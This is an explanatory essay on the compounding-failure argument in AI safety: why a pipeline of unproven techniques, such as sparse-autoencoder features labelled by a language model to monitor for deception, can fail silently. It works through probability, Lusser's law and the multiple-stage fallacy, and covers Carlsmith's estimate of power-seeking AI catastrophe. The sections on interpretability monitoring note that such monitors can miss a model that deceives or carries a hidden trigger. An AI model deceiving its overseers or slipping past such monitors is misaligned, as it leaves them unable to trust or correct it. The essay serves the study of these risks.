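# The compounding-failure argument: what happens when unproven research ideas are combined in one AI safety method

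## What the argument says and the terms it needs

The compounding-failure argument is that a method combining several new techniques is more likely to fail than any one of them, because it works only if they all do. It is a criticism of some proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The usual example comes from interpretability, the attempt to work out what an AI model computes by examining its internals.

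Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to know, before release, whether it deceives its users. The model's internal activity, as it processes text, consists of long lists of numbers, and the individual numbers seldom match anything a person could name. The company's researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents the activity using a few active features out of many thousands. A feature is a pattern in the activity that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as French text, flattery or a lie. People cannot study thousands of features by hand, so the researchers use automated interpretation, in which a second language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a one-line label for it. Often a language model also scores the label by testing how well it predicts where the feature becomes active. Someone then picks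 out the labels that suggest deception and monitors those features while the model works through a set of test conversations. If the features stay inactive, the company releases the model.

A method of this shape is a pipeline. Its stages are the SAE, the labelling, the selection of labels and the release decision, and each stage uses the output of the one before it. A handover is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. A pipeline can break at a handover even when the stages on both sides work correctly. For example, the SAE may find a real pattern and the labeller may correctly label it "deception", but the label may still mislead readers because the feature is active when the model reads about a liar and inactive when the model lies. A point of failure is any stage or handover whose breakdown can make the whole pipeline fail.

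This pipeline is also a chain (its parts are "in series", in engineering terms), so every stage must work. If the SAE forms no feature for the kind of deception at issue, good labels on the other features do not help. If it forms one but the labeller describes it as "dialogue in novels", nobody selects it for monitoring. Either way, the monitored features stay inactive, and the company sees exactly what it would have seen with an honest model. This is a silent failure, meaning a failure whose output looks normal. Labelling is an obvious place for silent failures, because a model that puts activity into words can "hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor", as the forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* puts it.

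Layers are the opposite arrangement, in which one working part is enough (engineers say "in parallel"). Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sketches such a scheme on its Alignment Science Blog. The company would audit an early, roughly expert-level system at several points while turning it into an assistant, using many methods at once. These would include interpretability and prompts that leave the usual format of a user talking to an assistant. One method can be enough to reveal a problem, even if the others miss it. Layers lose their value in a shared failure, when several parts fail from one cause. For example, every audit might rely on the same unrepresentative conversations.

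Real plans do not always fit neatly into one category. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan that looks mostly like a chain. Its ingredients include a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are. "If these ingredients work as hoped", the results would be a description of the algorithms inside a model during training, and flags on deceptive behaviour that developers could train against. But one ingredient, a tool for telling whether outputs look good for the right reasons, is labelled "optional", so it could presumably fail without making the rest of the plan fail.

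A technique is immature for a task if researchers haven't measured its reliability on that task, or have measured it only on easy cases. It is validated for the task if they have measured its reliability on hard cases too. An SAE could be validated for finding features about French but immature for finding features about deception, and the company could infer little about the second task from its record on the first.

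Researchers can get such measurements for a pipeline in a few ways. An end-to-end test runs the whole pipeline on a case where the right answer is known, such as a model deliberately trained to deceive. An ablation removes or replaces one part to measure what it contributes. A baseline is the simplest method for the same task. The natural baseline here is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect one property. The company would collect examples of honest and deceptive answers and train the probe to tell them apart, without using the features and labels.

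### The premises

With those terms the argument fits in four lines.

1. Each technique in the method may fail.
2. The method needs all of its techniques to work.
3. Nothing on the way catches a failure and corrects it.
4. So the method as a whole is less reliable than its weakest part.

The step to the conclusion is arithmetic. Suppose the weakest stage works on 70 models out of 100. The pipeline cannot succeed on the other 30, since it needs that stage and nothing repairs the damage, so 70 is its ceiling. If some other stage fails on even one of those 70, the pipeline drops below the ceiling. In symbols:

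P(whole works) ≤ min P(stage *i* works)

The inequality is strict if some stage fails in a case where the weakest one works. The argument doesn't assume that the failures are independent. "Less reliable" slightly overstates the result, because if all the stages failed on the same 30 models, the pipeline would be exactly as reliable as its weakest stage.

The three premises are empirical, and a critic has to establish them for each method separately. Nobody knows how often an immature technique fails. The word "fail" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody ever gets a research idea to work, for example if SAEs never isolate deception, or that a working technique errs on some share of cases, for example if an SAE misses one deceptive model in ten. The arithmetic applies to both, but the probabilities mean different things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

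Whether the method needs all its parts depends on how people build and use it. In the company's pipeline, a thousand wrong labels on features about French do no harm. If the SAE spreads deception over five features, any one of which would reveal the deception, the labeller can miss four of them and the pipeline still works. A pipeline that looks like a chain in a diagram can therefore have backups within a stage. The premise also treats every part as either working or failing, when many parts just get worse. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that anyone who studies how features connect across a model must insert several SAEs at once, which may degrade the model's performance more than one SAE does. The loss may be too large even if no part fails outright.

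The premise about uncaught failures seems the easiest to overlook, and a careful team can do the most about it. A researcher may notice that a suspicious label is wrong by reading the passages behind it. An end-to-end test on a deliberately deceptive model would show that something is wrong, but might not show where. But these checks are also techniques, and they may be as immature as the ones they test.

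Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't settle whether the company should use the pipeline. The pipeline may be less reliable than its SAE, but that is no reason to use the SAE alone, because an SAE doesn't make release decisions. The useful comparison is with another method for the same job, such as the probe. A four-stage pipeline could be less reliable than each of its stages and still beat every available baseline, in which case the company should use it but remain concerned about its reliability.

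### Where the argument comes from

The argument seems to have no founding text. It appears in replies and asides, usually directed at a particular proposal, and the clearest early version is a comment. In *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, Cleo Nardo (2022) asked whether the only workable strategy might be to throw "every half-baked protocol we have" at an advanced AI. Nardo's example combines four ideas. The AI picks at random from the best 1% of its possible actions, ranked by an approximation of human values plus a term that penalises large effects on the world. It can communicate only through a narrow text channel, and a human inspects a simplified, annotated version of its networks throughout. Nardo suspected that the combination would be safer than any one idea alone, but left open whether the AI would still be competent enough to be worth having.

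Charlie Steiner answered that engineers do combine safety features all the time, but that nobody designs a working fusion reactor by "taking twenty non-working designs and summing all their features". He gave Nardo four reasons:

- A feature helps only in the context of a particular design.
- Some of the features were bad ideas to begin with and can cancel the good ones.
- Some work against each other, as when one brings in outside resources and another seals the system off.
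- Useful interactions go unnoticed, because finding them takes careful tuning by someone who understands what produces fusion.

Steiner's argument differs from the four lines above and is in one way harsher. In the arithmetic, each part lowers the odds only through its own chance of failure, while Steiner adds that the parts can damage one another. He offers an analogy but no data, and he is writing about building a safe AI, whereas a monitoring pipeline like the company's only has to report on an AI. Still, his point about context applies well to handovers.

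John Wentworth separately objected under the same post that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases for roughly the same reasons, so stacking them helps less than one would hope. Another commenter on *Towards Hodge Podge Alignment* conjectured the reverse of the compounding-failure argument, that "well constructed" combinations are at least as safe as any of their components. The disagreement is partly about how the ideas are arranged. The conjecture fits ideas arranged in layers, and it depends mostly on what "well constructed" means. Nardo's own standard of proof, by contrast, is a chain, under which a combination is reliable only if its safety follows from the documented properties of the parts, experiments support it, and every smaller combination inside it is reliable too.

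The closest thing to a full-length statement of the argument in interpretability is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). It reviews twenty ways in which interpretability might reduce the risk from AI, compiled by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. One is to build trustworthy AIs near human level and have them interpret more powerful ones. Segerie called this scheme "very speculative", did not want civilisation's survival to rest on it, and described it as a "Godzilla strategy". The phrase comes from Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies*, which includes a comic passage about an engineer who hopes that software will correct the errors of increasingly unreliable computer chips. Software barely works on correct hardware, so this is like asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Segerie's objection resembles the compounding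 worry because the scheme relies on one unreliable part to correct another.

Segerie's main target was "enumerative safety", the hope of listing every feature in a model and inspecting the list for dangerous ones, which is the company's pipeline on a larger scale. He thought the strategy "doomed from the start". A feature that responds to guns may show that a model is dangerous or only that it can recognise a gun. Dangerous properties, such as the ability to hack, belong to the behaviour of the whole system, and a system can deceive even if no single part of it is dangerous. These objections would stand even if the SAE and the labels were perfect, because they concern the step from labels to a judgement about danger. Segerie claims that nobody can do that step. If he is right, the pipeline fails there without any compounding.

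His case studies come closer. One of them is itself a pipeline for finding weaknesses in an image classifier. An image generator designs a patch that makes the classifier mistake one object for another, researchers search for natural images that resemble the patch, and then they test whether those images fool the classifier as well. Segerie granted that the idea might in principle help against hidden deception but called it "so brittle", because a trigger that the generator cannot produce is one the search will never find. So an early stage sets a limit that later stages cannot lift. Elsewhere he considered building a large model's abilities out of smaller models that exchange messages in plain English. He liked the transparency and predicted "an engineering nightmare", with the robustness problems that small models always have. He does not go on from any of this to a general claim that combining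 immature ideas multiplies the risk, and people who cite him for one are reading it in. (Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected under the post that this was the wrong way to reason about new science at all.)

When Segerie later reviewed his own post, he had become more favourable to interpretability, mainly because SAEs had worked better than he expected. He admitted that he had been too confident, and now thought enumerative safety could turn out to be an endgame for the field. He was also somewhat more sympathetic to automated safety research, and gave the automated discovery of features in Claude as a good example. His remaining doubts were mostly about what one may conclude from the features, so better SAEs had changed his mind much more about one stage of the pipeline than about the handovers after it. He thought that finding a feature for sycophancy, the habit of telling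 users what they want to hear, did not amount to an audit for deception, since the model might use the feature only to recognise sycophancy in others. He also expected that an SAE trained on a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour would show no deception feature if the SAE's training text did not contain the trigger.

Other researchers think the field combines ideas too rarely. Stephen Casper, whose series of posts prompted Segerie's critique, complained that interpretability researchers fail to combine their techniques. Adam Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, used the history of chemistry to argue that progress often comes from combining approaches that look unpromising on their own.

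## How the chances of failure combine in a chain

Suppose the first stage of a pipeline works on 90 models out of 100, and the second works on 90% of the models that reach it, whichever models those are. Then 81 models (90% of 90) come through both stages. A third stage of the same quality leaves about 73, a fourth about 66 and a fifth about 59.

This is the product rule. It applies when the stages are independent, which means that learning whether one stage worked doesn't change the odds on any other. The chance that the whole chain works is then the product of the chances for its stages:

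P(whole works) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five stages that each work 99% of the time make a chain that works 95% of the time. At 90% each, the chain works 59% of the time, and at 70% each, it works 17% of the time. A chain becomes more likely to fail than to work at 69 stages if each stage works 99% of the time, at seven stages if each works 90% of the time, and at two if each works 70% of the time. A team that wants a five-stage chain to work 90% of the time needs stages that each work about 98% of the time, which nobody can justifiably claim for an immature technique.

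Engineers call the rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War and later on missile reliability in the United States. Mathematicians had long known that the chances of independent events multiply. But by the usual account, Lusser's team started from the proverb that a chain is as strong as its weakest link, and kept losing missiles until a mathematician, Erich Pieruschka, corrected them. The reliability of the weakest part is only an upper limit on the reliability of the whole missile. If parts fail independently, a missile with a thousand essential parts, each 99.9% reliable, works 37% of the time.

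### Counting the points of failure

Each new technique adds points of failure to a combined method, although people who worry about such methods sometimes say it multiplies them. A pipeline of five stages has four handovers, which makes nine points of failure, and a sixth stage would add two more (itself and one handover). The chance that the whole pipeline works is the product of the chances that each stage and each handover works. If each stage works 90% of the time and each handover works 99% of the time, the five-stage pipeline works 57% of the time. If the handovers also work only 90% of the time, it works 39% of the time.

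Interactions between stages are harder to count. Five stages form ten pairs and twenty form 190, so the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of stages. Charlie Steiner's worry about combined safety features was about interactions in which parts damage one another. Parts don't have to be next to each other to interact. In the company's deception monitor, choosing a larger SAE could leave the labeller's work as good as before but overwhelm the person who selects labels, two stages later, with ten times as many. Most pairs in a real pipeline probably never interact, so ten is an upper limit on the pairs the team has to check, and multiplying ten more failure chances into the estimate would be a mistake.

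When each stage in a chain has a small chance of failure, the chance that the chain fails is close to the sum of those chances. For five stages that each fail 1% of the time, the sum is 5% and the true figure is 4.9%. At 10% each, the sum is 50% and the true figure is 41%. At 30% each, the sum is 150%, which is impossible, and the true figure is 83%. The sum is too high because it counts a model twice when two stages fail on it, and such overlaps are rare only when failures are rare.

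### Stages that depend on each other

Real stages are seldom independent. They run on the same model and the same text, the same team often builds them, and a case that is hard for one may be hard for all. Two limits hold anyway, whatever the dependence:

1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) ≤ P(whole works) ≤ min pᵢ

Here *q* is a stage's chance of failing, so *q* = 1 − *p*. If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

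A pipeline can work no more often than its weakest stage. It works least often when the stages' failures overlap as little as possible. Suppose a pipeline has five stages, and each fails on ten out of 100 models. If no two stages fail on the same model, the failures spoil 50 models and the pipeline works on the other 50. If each stage fails on 30 models, the 150 failures could spoil all 100.

| Each of five stages works | Chain, if independent | Chain, worst case | Chain, best case |
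|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

For very reliable stages, the assumption of independence hardly matters, because the pipeline's possible success rates span only four percentage points. For stages at 70%, they run from 0% to 70%. Immature techniques are much more likely to be in the bottom row than the top one. So the reliability of each stage is least informative about the whole pipeline in the cases where people most want to use the argument, and they have to find out how the failures overlap.

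The formula that handles overlap is the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(B given A) is the chance that stage B works in the cases where stage A has worked. Each further stage adds another factor, the chance that it works if all the earlier stages have worked. This formula is always true. The product rule is the special case in which earlier successes don't change the chance that later stages work.

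In a chain they often make a helpful difference. Suppose nobody knows how good two new techniques are, and each is equally likely to be a poor one that works 50% of the time or a good one that works 90% of the time. On average each works 70% of the time. If the quality of one has nothing to do with the quality of the other, the two succeed together 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Now suppose that they are either both poor or both good, perhaps because both rest on the same assumption about how models store concepts. If both are poor they succeed together 25% of the time, if both are good they succeed together 81% of the time, and the average is 53%. Over two stages the gain is small, but over five it takes the chain from 17% to 31%. (Layers get the reverse, because they need their failures to fall in different places.)

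The example also shows how much early successes can raise the chance that later techniques will work. Before anyone tries the five techniques, each has a 70% chance of working. Once four have worked on a case, the good scenario is very likely the true one, and the fifth has an 87% chance of working. Multiplying 0.7 five times ignores this increase.

Dependence can also lower the chance of success. If one of the two techniques is good and the other is poor, they succeed together only 45% of the time. This could happen if the techniques trade off against each other. For example, the larger SAE in the company's monitor might be more likely to contain a deception feature but make that feature harder for people to find.

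### When one error is enough

Chains can also be very long. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. People have to type in more than 130 pieces of information to compute it. Rudin points out that if they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain an error. With 130 entries and independent errors, the product rule gives a 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.27 chance that a survey has no errors, so about 73% of surveys have at least one.

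Independence matters here as well. If a tired clerk makes ten mistakes on one survey and none on the next seven, far fewer surveys are affected than if the mistakes were independent. Without assuming independence, anywhere from 1% to 100% of surveys could be affected.

A typing error in a survey also doesn't always lead to a wrong bail decision. Rudin writes that such errors do sometimes determine the outcome, but a score built from 130 answers may barely change when one of them is slightly off. If one mistake in a hundred changes the decision, and an average survey contains 1.3 mistakes, about 1.3% of people would get the wrong decision because of a typing error. That is serious for the people affected, but far below the 73% chance that a survey contains at least one error. The survey is therefore a chain only if the standard is that every answer must be correct, since most errors would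 leave the decision unchanged.

Before multiplying probabilities, a critic has to ask how one error would affect the final result. One wrong character makes a password fail, because the computer accepts only an exact match. One wrong survey entry matters when it counts heavily toward the score or when the person was already close to the cutoff, and it matters less when other entries contain the same information. In the company's monitor, the thousands of feature labels are like the survey entries, and the SAE is more like the password. Treating each label as a link in the chain would give an estimated success rate of practically zero for a monitor that might work quite well.

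Rudin recommends using a simpler model. She reports that a list of three rules, which needs only a person's age and number of past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS. With two entries and the same 1% error rate, 2% of the forms would contain a mistake. Each mistake would probably matter more, because the prediction would depend on only two entries. Even so, the other 128 entries seem unnecessary if they don't improve accuracy, as do the extra stages of a pipeline when a simple probe does equally well.

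### Judging a chain by feel

People are not good at multiplying these chances in their heads. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. For example, one bet might be that a coin lands heads, and the other that seven marbles drawn in a row are all red, from a bag where 90% are red and each marble is put back after it is drawn. The coin is the slightly better bet, at 50% against 48%, but people focus on the 90% chance for each draw and overestimate the chance of drawing seven reds.

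People's choices showed that they judged the probability of a compound event to be too close to that of its components. They overestimated how likely the event was when every part had to happen, and underestimated it when only one did. Anyone who makes the same mistake in engineering will overestimate the reliability of a chain, where every part must work, and underestimate the reliability of layers, where only one must.

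It is less clear how far the habit carries over. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, remarked that earlier experiments had demonstrated the exaggeration without explaining it. She varied whether events were repeated or one-off, whether they were causally linked, and whether people answered in percentages or chances. Her results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations, so a single correction probably won't fit every case.

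More recently, *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) modelled people's estimates as correct probabilities plus random noise, without assuming any special strategy. Noise alone will sometimes lead a person to rate "A and B" as more likely than A, though it can't be. The model predicts that this error will happen most often when the two true probabilities are close, and never more than half the time. If that is right, the error should be common when a team adds a stage that nearly always works, because the longer chain is then only slightly less likely to succeed than the shorter one, and noise can easily reverse their ranking.

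All this supports the compounding-failure argument as a corrective. A researcher who judges a combination of four techniques promising because each one is promising is probably making the mistake that Bar-Hillel found. But her subjects were choosing between gambles, where each event has a definite chance. People who estimate the prospects of an AI safety method have no such numbers, and if they supply their own, they can instead underestimate the method's chance of success.

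### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave this opposite error its name. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes someone who lists the stages an outcome requires, assigns each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a small number. This method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that go on to happen.

The multiplication is correct, but people make mistakes in choosing the probabilities. Each stage's probability should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded, but people estimate it from the world as it is today. Even those who know this rule tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise teaches them less than experiencing one. People also forget that there may be several ways to reach the end, which would make some of the listed stages optional. And they favour probabilities near the middle.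 Anyone who gives each stage about 50% can make the result as low as they like by listing more stages, which is a temptation for a sceptic. Arbital adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, since giving a late stage 90% looks to them like a beginner's mistake.

The standard example comes from Nate Silver, the American election forecaster. In August 2015 he published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, accumulating delegates and an endgame at the convention. According to Arbital, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance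 of passing the other two, while his chance on prediction markets was 75%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

The market price doesn't show that Silver's 2% forecast was absurd. He could have been right about the total but wrong about how he divided it among the stages. The chance could have been 2% for the first four stages together and 75% for the last two together. Arbital concedes this and places the error only in the late stages. Raising the last two stages to 75% together, while leaving the first four at 50% each, triples the forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%, which is still a confident prediction that Trump would lose.

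Silver changed his mind slowly. In December 2015, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts, he added a note to the six stages saying that the hardest hurdles were still ahead. By early January he put Trump's chances at 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. In May he published a long post-mortem. He mainly admitted that the early numbers were "subjective odds" written as percentages, not the output of a statistical model. The modern nomination system dates only from 1972 and offered too little data for anything better. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion thread about the post-mortem, quotes him as saying that 2 or 5% had been too low and that 10 or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate".

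Raising the probability of each of the six stages from 50% to 70% is enough to raise the forecast about sevenfold, from 1.6% (0.5⁶) to 12% (0.7⁶). I doubt anyone could have told from the evidence in August 2015 whether 50% or 70% was the better figure for "heightened scrutiny".

Sam Wang, who runs a rival election site at Princeton, also criticized the revision. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016), he agreed that the lack of a real model was the mistake, but thought that putting a number like 10 to 12% on a matter of taste gave "the appearance of rigor, but not the substance". He suspected that nobody would have seen a revised figure if Trump had lost. Wang had relied on the polls, which pointed clearly to Trump. Pollsters ask about the final outcome directly, without listing stages, much as an end-to-end test checks the final result of a pipeline.

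Jeff Kaufman argued in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that one surprising election can't show whether staged estimates are a bad method in general. He was replying to Yudkowsky, whose other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would succeed. Kaufman had made the estimate by listing everything that could go wrong, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman answered that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, and had said so in a footnote. He had also looked for alternative routes and found none worth counting. He put physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and simulating it, at under 0.1%. He admitted that it is very hard to properly imagine the earlier steps succeeding, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that unnamed problems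 alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman's best counterexample is the conversion funnel. A company that wants to know how many visitors to its website will end up paying breaks the process into steps, estimates the rate for each and multiplies. Kaufman wrote that these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. I think the funnel works because the company can count how many people reach the payment page and how many of those pay, so each rate is already conditional on the earlier steps and doesn't have to be imagined. Silver had no such counts for the stages of a Trump campaign, which would happen only once.

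### Carlsmith's six premises

The fallacy came into AI safety mainly through a dispute over one report. Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and first made it public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out. Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe from such systems by 2070, using six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

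1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
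6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, which Carlsmith treated as a rough estimate. Low and high values for the premises gave a range of about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10%.

He had also anticipated the objection. He warned in the report that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, and that adding premises tends to push the total down. He also pointed out that the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false, so he regarded the product as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is weaker support than it looks, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent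 across the versions. He also noted that a short argument can hide necessary steps, which can push the total up.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ for the whole chain. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected the argument's multi-step format. He thought that if the first few stages come true, some underlying force probably makes the later ones likely too, much as four successes in a row raise the odds that the fifth technique will work.

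Soares also ran the test on himself. His numbers for the three-premise version came to 77%, and his numbers for the six-premise version, which he chose quickly, came to 69%. The format lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was the one warning about its effect. That is still much smaller than the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77%, which Soares took as a sign of real disagreement about AI. Carlsmith's figures support that reading. His two lowest, both 40%, are for the premises about how hard the technical problem is and whether the damage would keep growing. Changing both to 90% and leaving the rest alone raises his total to 26%.

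People can easily end up arguing about a premise that has little effect on the total. In later comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky mocked the report for giving "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter replied that this was false as stated, because the 80% referred to strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system. His own estimate for that premise was about 90%. Setting it to 100% only raises the total from 5.1% to 6.4%.

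Carlsmith had restated his argument as a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares replied that this changed nothing. In that version humanity is safe if any one of the premises fails, and moderate guesses about many escape routes push the answer up, just as moderate guesses about many hurdles push it down. (The title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* refers to this reversal.) He then wrote a chain for survival, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplied together, these give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse these numbers, but used them to show that the same modest doubt, applied to the conditions for survival, makes catastrophe the likely outcome.

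Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted the list, since humanity might well survive without all three. He thought that whoever writes down an argument has to judge correctly how much it depends on several claims all being true. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them does need every part, so one should multiply the probabilities. Where a hidden cause links the stages, he would make that cause a premise. If Trump's nomination depended mainly on whether he was an unusually good campaigner, a forecaster should have considered that question first.

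I find Carlsmith more persuasive on this point. Soares shows that the format biases people, and his own eight points are decent evidence of that. But we can only tell whether a particular list of stages is a list of requirements by looking at the case, not from a general rule about formats.

### Putting numbers on a safety pipeline

The conclusion of the compounding-failure argument, as stated, is only that a chain is less reliable than its weakest part. The multiple-stage fallacy doesn't undermine that conclusion, but it casts doubt on the next step, which critics often take without noticing, from "less reliable" to a specific, very low number. A critic who gives five immature techniques a 50% chance each and concludes that the pipeline has a 3% chance of working hasn't learned anything about the pipeline, because dividing it into ten steps at 50% each would have given 0.1%.

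If each stage of the company's four-stage monitor, considered by itself, seems to have a 70% chance of doing its job, multiplying the four chances gives 24%. But each later stage's chance should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier stages worked. If the SAE has isolated deception cleanly, the passages in which the feature is active will have something obvious in common, so the labeller's task is easier than usual and its chance might be 85%. A clear label is easy to select, so selection might have a 90% chance, and the release decision might have 90% too. With the SAE still at 70%, the total is now 48%, twice the earlier figure. I made these numbers up, and someone who expects the stages to work against each other could make up others that give a total below 24%, so neither total should be trusted.

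How reliable the multiplication is depends on which of the two meanings of "fail" applies. If the question is whether researchers will ever get four new ideas to work, the stages are one-off events like Silver's, the ideas may well succeed or fail together, and multiplying guesses is least reliable. If the question is how often a finished pipeline errs, the stages are more like Kaufman's funnel, and the team can measure their success rates. It needs a set of models for which it already knows the right answer. It records how often the first stage succeeds on them, then how often the second succeeds on the cases the first got right, and so on. If success at every stage means a correct final answer, the product of those rates is the pipeline's exact success rate on that set, with no assumption about independence.

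The rates that researchers publish usually come from testing one technique alone, on inputs chosen for the test. A stage that does well on those inputs may do much worse on the output of the stage before it.

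## How errors pass from one stage to the next

The product rule treats each stage as either working or failing, but the effect of a flawed output depends on later stages.

Sometimes an error stays about the same size as it passes from one stage to the next. Suppose the company's SAE has a feature that is active on lies but also on sarcasm. The labeller calls it "insincere remarks", the team monitors it, and a few harmless jokes set off the alarm, but the monitor is still useful.

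A stage can also drop information that a later stage needs, even if everything it passes on is true. Take the problem "Anna picked 12 apples and Ben picked three times as many. How many did they pick together?" If the first stage passes on only the numbers and the question, the next stage receives "12; 3; total apples", which is consistent with Ben having picked 3 apples, 15 or 36.

Amplification means that a stage's output is further from the truth than its input. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives an example from a chain of language models that analyses a company's accounts. The first model reports the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second calculates that the cost rose 8.3% in a year. If the previous year's figure was correct, the cost actually fell by 4%, so a 13% error in one number turned a fall into a rise.

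The reverse is repair, where a stage gets a wrong input but produces a right output. If speech-recognition software writes "their" for "there", a translation program can often work out the right word from the rest of the sentence.

When errors can be measured by size, how they accumulate depends on each stage's gain, the factor by which it multiplies the error in its input. Suppose each of five stages adds a new error of 1%, always in the same direction. With a gain of 1, the final error is 5%. With a gain of 2, it is 31%. With a gain of one half, it is just under 2%, and it stays below 2% however many more stages the team adds. A long pipeline that shrinks errors can therefore be more accurate than a short one that magnifies them.

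When an output is simply right or wrong, two stages combine like this:

P(final answer right) = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here *p* is the chance that the first stage is right, *a* is the chance that the second stage gives the right answer from a right input, and *r* is the chance that it does so from a wrong one. If *p* and *a* are both 0.9, the product rule, which leaves out *r*, gives an 81% chance that the final answer is right. If *r* is 0.5, the actual chance is 86%. But if the handover between stages loses so much information that *a* falls to 0.6, the chance is 59%, even with *r* still at 0.5.

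### Losses when no stage breaks

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses when its later stages don't receive the original problem. They solved each maths problem with four calls to the same language model. The first call lists the quantities and the question, the next writes out the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In the strict version, each call after the first receives only the previous call's output. In the second version, it also receives the original problem. Both versions use the same instructions and length limits. The "decomposition tax" is the second version's accuracy minus the strict version's.

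The tests covered 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 200 problems from each of two collections, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. The largest tax was 40.5 percentage points, for Google's gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. That model solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict pipeline, 55.5% when every stage had the problem, and 79.5% in a single call with no pipeline. Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline under matched settings, 17 had a tax statistically distinguishable from zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard.

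Nobody had injected an error into these pipelines. The extra length of the instructions didn't explain the improvement, since accuracy did not improve when Bu and colleagues gave three models the GSM-Hard problems with nearly every word blanked out. Leaving in half of the words also recovered almost none of the loss, although the team had predicted that it would recover a good part. People usually can't solve a maths problem with half its words missing. Leaving in three quarters of the words recovered between 15% and 40% of the loss.

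One fix is to change what a stage passes on. In a three-stage pipeline, gemma-3-12B had a tax of 36.5 points when one stage had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The tax fell to 7.0 points when the stage also had to list "every relationship stated between them", the information that was lost in the apple problem. Adding this requirement lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

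The other repair is to show the original problem again to a single stage. Bu and colleagues tested this on seven models, using a pipeline whose only badly lossy handover was in the middle. On all seven models and both collections, showing the problem to the stage just after that handover worked better than showing it to the stage just before, even though more of the pipeline depends on the earlier stage. For gemma-3-12B, showing it to the stage after the handover recovered 23.5 points, compared with 25.0 for showing it to every stage. Showing it to the stage before the handover made MATH-500 results slightly worse on all seven models. A likely reason for the difference is that whatever the earlier stage gains from the problem still has to pass through the lossy handover.

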